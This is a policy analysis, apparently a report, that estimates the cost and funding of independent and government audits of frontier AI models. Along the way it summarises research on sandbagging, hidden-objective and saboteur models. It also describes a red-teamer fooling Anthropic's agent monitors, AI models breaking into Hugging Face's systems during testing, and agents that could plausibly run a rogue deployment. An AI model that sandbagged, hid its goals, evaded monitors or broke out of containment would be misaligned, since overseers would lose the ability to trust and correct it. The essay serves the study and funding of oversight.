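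Suppose the model in the illustration has a trillion parameters in total. It needs 2 terabytes of memory, which is 25 H100s' worth. In practice the auditor rents 32, because the chips come in machines of eight, and four months' rental costs about $276,000. The chips could do the entire forward pass in under two days, so the auditor is mostly paying to keep them available. Hosting a model with ten times as many parameters for four months costs about $2.2 million.

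Research groups can save money by sharing a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps large open models loaded and lets many researchers use the same copy. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, such as setting three neurons in the sixteenth layer to a fixed value to see how the answer changes. The software turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers, which insert the operations into the model's normal run and return only the results the researcher asked for. Researchers don't have to load the weights themselves or transfer petabytes of activations. If ten groups shared the 32 chips, each would pay about $7,000 a month.

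Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at 184 papers on the internals of language models. About 61% of those published since February 2023 still used models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much better open models existed. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of running large models.

Taxpayers fund the service. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded it $9 million, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government grants, showed $6.2 million committed as of October 2025. The full cost is higher because NDIF runs on DeltaAI, a separately funded computing cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NSF awarded DeltaAI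 nearly $25 million in 2023 and another $4.9 million later, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M for Delta, DeltaAI*. Only part of that money counts toward NDIF's cost, because the cluster also serves many other projects.

A public service like this can only host models with public weights. For a closed frontier model, the developer would have to run something similar itself. The developer already keeps many copies loaded for its customers, so lending one to auditors probably costs it much less than the market rent, at least when its chips are not fully booked.

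### Which of these methods are worth buying

An auditor needs to know what each step adds because their prices differ so much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three kinds of audit. They trained small networks to act as the auditor and varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the internals in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but that access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response.

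The third audit, which tested for lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, is the closest to a deep evaluation. The auditing networks had at most 30,000 parameters and trained on at most 3,000 queries per model. Seeing one hidden layer helped them a great deal, and seeing more added little. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lies absent from their training, more access did not always help, but using larger networks still did. This evidence suggests that the most valuable part of white-box access costs almost nothing to use once someone has loaded the model and the developer has agreed.

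The case for autoencoders is weaker. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model, each with a hidden behavior such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behavior in about 37% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that generate many varied prompts automatically, and they raised this above 50%. White-box tools helped on some models, mostly the easier ones, and autoencoders helped less than the best white-box tools. Autoencoders did better in some cases. For example, the agent never found the opposition to AI regulation in one group of models by conversation, but with autoencoders it saw features about "AI governance and oversight" and guessed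 correctly.

Anthropic's own earlier exercise suggests the opposite. In 2025 the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents and found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success.

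The two results are compatible. AuditBench's behaviors show up in conversation if the agent asks the right question, so better questions help most. Examining internals should help more when a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, or when the behavior is so rare that no reasonable number of prompts would trigger it. Neither exercise tested those cases directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has spent more on autoencoders than almost anyone, wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

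A sensible auditor would therefore always pay for probes, but buy autoencoders for at most a few layers. In the illustration, five versions of the autoencoder for each of four layers would cost about $81,000, compared with $6 million for the full set.

### Fine-tuning and the auditors' time

AISI has published unusually precise figures for staff time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team of three or four people prepared five models, and a second team of three or four had to find the ones that were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability in a test. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The first team gave the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the second team.

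The investigators first had 160 person-hours, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. One probe pointed to a real sandbagger, but probes also reacted to the odd habits, and the team didn't know which readings to trust. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they raised their score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing.

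Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct example from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs only the full score. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Even so, the step is well worth its cost. The computing costs almost nothing, and the expense is in setting up the training and rerunning the tests afterwards.

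The cost of the measured hours depends on pay. Suppose a person-year of 2,000 hours costs $200,000 to $500,000, including benefits and overhead, with government institutes near the bottom of the range and private specialists near the top. The 240 hours of the final contest would then cost $24,000 to $60,000, and that investigation mostly got the wrong answer. This figure excludes the time the teams had already spent developing most of their methods. At the same rates, Apollo's six-person pilot at OpenAI would cost $400,000 to $1 million.

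### What auditing agents save

AI agents now do a growing part of this work. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three kinds that the company built. One investigates a model freely, another writes and runs tests for a given behavior, and a third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. On the hidden-objective task, a single investigating agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used the task while developing them.

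The agents are cheap to run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that a basic automated audit, in which an agent works through a scenario with the model and produces a transcript, costs $0.80 to $1.50. A more elaborate version that uses extra computing to make the scenario look less like a test costs $19 to $34. The difference is a good measure of the extra cost of testing models that can recognize tests.

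An experiment at Anthropic shows how much of an audit people still have to do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who audits Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

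The agent's summary report identified only one of the three. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to sabotage the company, and had scored the individual transcripts correctly. That evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary, because the honest models in the experiment also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

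At the basic price, 2,100 transcripts cost between $1,700 and $3,200. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 175 hours to read them all, so the agent saved most of that time, as well as the work of holding the conversations. But it could not decide which evidence mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same weakness in their agents, which often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, or used a good tool a few times and then went back to chatting.

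Two hours is also a best case, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide. The AISI team took far longer and did much worse against models that other people had designed to fool them. Agents reduce the cost of collecting evidence so much that experts account for most of the remaining cost.

### Containment

Besides protecting the weights, an auditor has to keep the model from doing harm during the tests. Running stored text through a model and recording its activations carries little risk of such harm, since the model takes no actions. The risk is greater when the auditor gives the model tools, particularly after fine-tuning has removed its safeguards.

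In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's safety testing. Axios took the incident as evidence that some of the riskiest behavior can appear during testing, before release. The harm fell on a company outside the test, so a developer or evaluator that spends less on containment shifts some of the risk to others. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that better isolation and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

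According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside inquiry afterwards was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. Their 18 person-days would cost $14,000 to $36,000 at the rates above.

Any estimate of the cost of good containment is rough. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the weights and trade secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This costs little but makes the team less efficient. To contain the model, the auditor needs an isolated network, complete logs and somebody who can stop a run at any hour, since agents may work through the night. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time staff. Over four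 months that is 1.4 person-years, or $280,000 to $700,000, which is close to the cost of the audit team. An auditor could save much of this by running agents only during certain weeks, or by using software that monitors the runs and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

### The bill for four months

The table combines these figures into a costing for one audit, with six auditors and with autoencoders for four layers. The forward pass and fine-tuning can run on the hosted chips when they are idle.

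| Item | What it rests on | 100 billion active parameters | 1 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Estimate | $276,000 | $2.2 million |
| Autoencoders for four layers | Formula checked against Gemma Scope | $81,000 | $170,000–$1.7 million |
| 2,100 automated audits | Measured prices; assumed to rise tenfold for the larger model | $1,700–$71,000 | $17,000–$710,000 |
| Six auditors | Actual team size, assumed pay | $400,000–$1 million | $400,000–$1 million |
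| Round-the-clock watch | Estimate | $280,000–$700,000 | $280,000–$700,000 |
| Total | | $1.0–$2.1 million | $3.1–$6.4 million |

The first total is in line with the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues expect for a moderate-assurance audit. Computing makes up between a fifth and a third of it, and staff the rest. For the larger model, computing makes up about three quarters of the total, and most of that is hosting. A funder with a fixed budget could probably keep paying the auditors as models grow, but would have to rely increasingly on the developer to provide the chips. The developer could then limit an audit by limiting access to the chips, even if it paid none of the auditors' salaries.

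## Independent evaluators funded by donations, free access and contracts

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) already works under such a split. Donors pay its staff, while developers supply the models and many of the tokens. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming independent. It mainly studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents.

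### Who pays METR

Nearly all of METR's income comes from donations. Its first grant on an institutional scale came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. The grant is for developing tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run them (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled funds. The list of supporters gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether METR relies mostly on one or two of them. The list also includes AISI, and METR earns a little from advising the European AI Office, so some of its money comes from governments.

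In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Its website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, not counting its leaders. At the pay assumed for the audit team above, $200,000 to $500,000 per person-year, those 32 people would cost $6.4 million to $16 million a year. The new commitments would cover that for more than four years, though METR is hiring and donors may spread out their payments.

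METR's funding was tighter in the past. In an earlier appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, wrote that fundraising was to some degree holding back recruitment, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and its rule on donations from their employees has become stricter. When Barnes wrote that appeal, METR was willing to take gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule probably costs METR a lot in donations, since many of the people who worry about AI risk and have money to give work at those companies.

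The exception is free tokens, which METR calls "significant" and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR puts no dollar value on them, but an evaluator that tested five models a year, with the 400 week-long attempts costed earlier for each, would receive roughly $2 million to $10 million worth of tokens. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

### What the money buys

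METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, covers March to June. The main product was a Frontier Risk Report, for which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies use them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

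As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. With only modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the software was not checking the researcher's notes, as it would check the reasoning of a model that reasons in writing. If it had been, it would have caught the plan almost immediately. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

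Three weeks of one person's time costs $12,000 to $30,000 at the rates above. That is very little for a finding of this kind, but an outsider with any budget would still have needed the company's permission to attack its monitoring systems.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what an evaluator can do with much less access. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low as of July. Its report was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of that report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". If each of the three had spent two full weeks on it, their time would have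 cost $24,000 to $60,000.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had only the report to go on, so they could not check whether Anthropic had left out incidents or had run its experiments as described.

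Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

The terms for later work are different. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, five days before the review came out. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

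On November 5, two publications followed from an assessment in which Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

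METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. METR had far more evidence for its conclusions than in the October review, but readers could check much less of it.

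### Evaluators that sell their work

Apollo Research, Irregular and EquiStamp do evaluations for a fee. A company like this can also raise capital from investors, which a non-profit can't. Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. That is about as much as METR raised in its best six months, but Irregular's investors expect a return.

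Selling evaluations helps cover costs because each test has its own budget. An evaluator can charge more when a model needs longer tasks or more staff, without having to persuade a foundation a year in advance. But there are few frontier developers to sell to, and a firm with five equal clients loses a fifth of its revenue when one leaves. Investors who want growth will also expect much of it to come from the companies that the firm evaluates.

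Clients also decide which questions are worth paying for. METR's best-known finding is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced software developers overestimate how much AI helps their productivity. Both findings are useful to governments and the public, but an AI company would have had little reason to commission the second study.

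A commercial interest does not make an evaluator's advice wrong. Apollo sells the early testing it recommends, but METR, which had no fee to gain, made much the same case for it in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

Some non-profits combine donations and fees. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million donation from a single donor in October 2026. Epoch AI's past clients include METR; xAI, which paid for model evaluations in 2025; and Anthropic, which paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.

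### AVERI and the AI Safety Fund

Brundage launched AVERI in January 2026. Like METR, it relies on donations, but his *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank trying to work out how to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". It therefore needs less access to secret models than METR does, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could do less to delay its work.

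AVERI sought $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That comes to about $464,000 per person-year, near the top of the pay range assumed above. The $7.5 million it had raised by launch would last about 14 months at that rate. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if customers and insurers began to demand audits.

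TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts computing credits but no cash from frontier developers. It does accept donations from AI company employees, and The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is a fair defence of their motives, but employees often own shares, so they may also lose money if an audit goes badly. METR avoids this possible conflict of interest by refusing donations from them.

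Developers have also given money through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund makes research grants, for instance to develop new tests, and doesn't pay for regular audits of Forum members' models. Even if it did, $10 million would cover only 5 to 10 four-month audits of the smaller model costed above. An intermediary weakens the link between a company and any one evaluator, but the companies can still decide whether to put more money into the fund.

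### Access as a favour

METR refuses payment to keep its findings unbiased, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and that, "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing windows and capped connections described earlier to this dependence. Developers don't need to threaten an evaluator, because they can invite a more agreeable one next time.

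Access was already a problem in 2024, when the essay *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* tried to correct the common belief that METR had standing access to models before their release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR listed companies' willingness to grant access as one factor in whether it would become an auditor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial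 auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

The points about staff and authority are both correct. Six people at Anthropic are nearly a quarter of the 25 technical staff that METR names, and teams of that size at five companies would take 30 people. No funding model would fix the lack of authority, but a law requiring audits could if it also gave auditors the right to see what they need.

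SE Gyges's argument is less convincing if the claim is that METR therefore goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026 METR published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access five months later, and METR then published the finding about the early-warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published these reviews.

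These publications are weaker evidence about what METR has not been able to study. The public sees the reviews that companies allowed, on subjects they agreed to open, but not the requests that companies turned down or the questions an evaluator decided not to raise. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition and, leaving aside the tokens, probably the financial one. It is hard to see how a team that works on Anthropic's equipment, in Anthropic's offices, could meet the operational one.

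Relying on donations instead of payment from developers still helps, though it protects an evaluator's conclusions better than its access to models. If a developer shuts METR out, METR can keep paying its staff and studying other companies' models, whereas a firm that relies on contracts loses both income and access. But donors give partly because of METR's access, and its progress report to them opens with its "unprecedented access" to four companies. An evaluator that lost access everywhere would probably find it harder to raise money too.

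### How far donations can go

One good reason to rely on donors is that they can provide money quickly. METR raised $71 million in half a year, without waiting for a new law or a government budget. Donors can also support work that criticizes both governments and companies, and tools that others use for free. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

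Donations are unpredictable. Donors have no obligation to renew a grant, and they may move to another cause just as models become more expensive to test. Donations also have to pay for things that attract little enthusiasm, such as security. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets must pay for protection every year.

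Some donors also have a stake in AI companies. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. METR's donation page rules out donations from employees of frontier companies but doesn't mention investors in those companies.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleges that METR depends on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The allegation is poorly supported, because METR's list of donors does not name Good Ventures, and holding shares is not evidence that a donor influenced a finding. The concern applies more directly to AVERI, since Good Ventures is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which funds AVERI. Evaluators could address much of this concern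 by publishing how much each large donor gives and which AI companies' shares that donor holds.

Donations also don't rise automatically with the cost of testing. By the estimates above, a four-month audit of a model with 1 trillion active parameters costs $3.1 million to $6.4 million, so METR's $71 million would pay for 11 to 23 audits if it spent the money on nothing else. If developers supplied all the computing, METR would pay only for auditors and the round-the-clock watch, at $680,000 to $1.7 million per audit, and the $71 million would pay for roughly 40 to 100 audits.

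## Government institutes funded from taxes in Britain and the United States

Taxes can fund more testing than donations have so far. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about $80 million a year to spend, more than METR raised in its best six months. The American center that does similar work gets an eighth as much as AISI. Politicians can change both institutions' budgets, priorities and freedom to publish.

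### Britain's institute

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The government's spending review of June 2025 provided the £240 million for those four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

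DSIT described this money as enough "to maintain current operations", but it meant a 9% cut followed by three years without an increase, and inflation would have reduced the budget's real value further. According to AISI's research on test-time compute, measuring what models can do would take more and more tokens over the same years.

The government changed course a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year budget. The announcement gives no period for the money, but if the government spreads it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute will have £100 million a year. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the same government budget created a separate National Agentic Security Unit, with £40 million to detect and respond to AI agents that escape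 their intended controls.

On its website, the AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, besides people who work on policy, operations and strategy. It calls itself a startup within government, and several of its leaders came from AI companies. The chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the pay assumed earlier, $200,000 to $500,000 per person-year, 100 technical staff would cost $20 million to $50 million, or between a quarter and three fifths of the £60 million budget. (The exchange rate here is the one in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which makes £120 million worth $161 million.)

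The institute gets some of its computing from outside its budget, through priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion and are shared with other researchers. These computers are useful for studying open models and for white-box experiments like the sandbagging contest described earlier, but much less useful for studying closed models, because developers don't hand over the weights.

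Research grants are a smaller expense than testing and in-house research. The institute speaks of mobilizing more than £15 million in grants, about a quarter of one year's budget, spread over several years. Some of the grant money comes from the companies it tests. A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Support from Microsoft and others brought the fund to more than £27 million.

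OpenAI provides about a fifth of that fund, and its money goes to outside researchers rather than the people who test OpenAI's models. Losing it would still be awkward for the institute. A much larger arrangement of this kind is planned for the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury is giving the lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI and its job is to detect biological threats, so the credits don't pay for anyone to evaluate the two companies, but they do give the government a reason to stay on good terms with both.

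### A ceiling on the cost per model

The institute had evaluated more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Suppose it had £66 million a year throughout those 25 months:

> £66 million × 25/12 ÷ 30 models ≈ £4.6 million per model, or about $6 million

This figure is a rough ceiling, since the same money also paid for grants, policy advice, research on safeguards and free software such as Inspect, which other evaluators use to run their tests. Spending on a typical model was probably far lower. But the calculation leaves out the public computers and anything the developers provided for free. The cost per model also varies widely around the average, because a test network like Zero Energy is expensive to build but cheap to reuse.

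The institute tested about 14 models a year. By the estimates above, 14 four-month audits of models with 1 trillion active parameters would cost $43 million to $90 million. The planned budget of about $80 million would cover most of that range but leave little or nothing for research. If developers supplied the computing, the remaining cost, for auditors and the round-the-clock watch, would be only $10 million to $24 million, and the 14 audit teams would need less than a third of the technical staff.

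So Britain could afford much deeper evaluations than most of those it runs now, if developers allowed them. A larger budget would not have given AISI more than its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute describes its early access to models as the result of close collaboration with the companies, which leaves it in much the same position as METR. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a magazine article on whether the institute is still fit for purpose, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

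### The American center

The American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

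Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the U.S. institute in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the assumed pay, that would employ 20 to 50 people if none of it went to computing. It could instead pay for one to three of the four-month audits of the larger model, or for 6 to 15 if developers supplied the chips.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only sets how much Congress may provide, and the money needs a separate appropriation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need. He also offered and withdrew an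 amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

| Institute and budget | Money per year | Staff it could pay if it bought nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, planned for 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | 160–400 |
| US center, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | 20–50 |
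| US center under the House bill | $20 million | 40–100 |
| US center under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 200–500 |

The center's independence is in more doubt than its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has since also served as the center's acting director.

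Critics told the Associated Press that the center might soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but if the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check.

Before it stopped publishing, the center could produce public work with very little money. In July, the center and the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

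### Compared with what companies spend

In July 2026 Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, said that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget in just over an hour and the American center's in about eight minutes.

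Dixon's figure probably includes more than computing, and more companies than the few that train frontier models. But even a tenth of it would be £50 billion a year, and the British institute's budget would last less than eleven hours at that rate. An evaluator doesn't need to match a developer's spending, just as a bridge inspector doesn't need enough money to build the bridge. The gap matters more for hiring, because companies with this much money can easily outbid a government for the same few hundred specialists. It also suggests that the companies could pay for a great deal of testing with a small share of what they spend.

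### Why a public body might do the testing itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make the most systematic argument for government testing. They compared nine systems of compulsory auditing, eight American and one European. These cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

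How much public bodies do themselves varies widely between industries. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the public body only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the work themselves where the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information is sensitive, and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Governments also do more where a few firms dominate the market, partly because there are fewer audits to carry out.

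This reasoning favors having a public body run white-box evaluations of frontier AI. An auditor who finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon has produced dangerous information, and a government can give its staff security clearances and access to classified knowledge about such weapons. Test questions also have to stay secret, since a model trained on them would appear safer or more capable than it is. The tests need expensive specialists and follow no settled standard, so a thorough private audit is hard to tell from a careless one. There are so few frontier developers that even a slow public body could get through the work.

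Stein and colleagues would leave other parts to private firms under public supervision, including simple black-box tests and audits of a company's management and security. They would also let outside experts do sensitive work if the public body appoints them. This division doesn't have to be permanent. In aviation and health care, public bodies learned enough from direct access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

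The study's main weakness is that it describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It assumes that governments have mostly matched the auditor to the task. It also scores each industry from 1 to 3 on features like those above, and its result for AI depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Audited activity | Average score | Public staff on audits | Staff scaled to the US AI industry of 2024 |
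|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.9 in this framework. The low end is between the scores for financial securities and power grids, where private auditors do much of the checking, and the high end is above the score for nuclear plants. Someone who thinks AI risks are modest could therefore accept the framework and still prefer private auditors. AI models' hacking results since 2024 make the low end harder to defend.

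Stein and colleagues conclude from the staffing figures that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. The scaling is shaky because it increases 40 nuclear specialists to more than 1,250 on the basis that the AI industry is larger, and they admit that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits. Their other estimate, that investigating a single threat takes up to a dozen auditors, is easier to apply. At that rate, testing one model for four threats (help with hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and loss of control) would take up to 48 people at once. The American center could barely staff one such team, even if everybody it could afford to employ was an auditor.

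Companies have let METR, a private organization, test their internal models, so the argument from sensitive information is also weaker than it seems. A public body can add classified knowledge and, if the legislature grants it, a legal right to see the model. So far, neither institute has gained access to closed models through such a right.

### Budgets, pay and political direction

Stein and colleagues themselves rate the resources of public bodies as inflexible. In October 2025, for example, the British government fixed a flat sum for four years, although frontier models' hacking abilities were growing quickly. It added the £120 million only after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. The House bill would fix the American figure for six years. A tax-funded budget can rise by more than a charge tied to costs would, but it rises when politicians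 are worried, which may be after the harm has happened.

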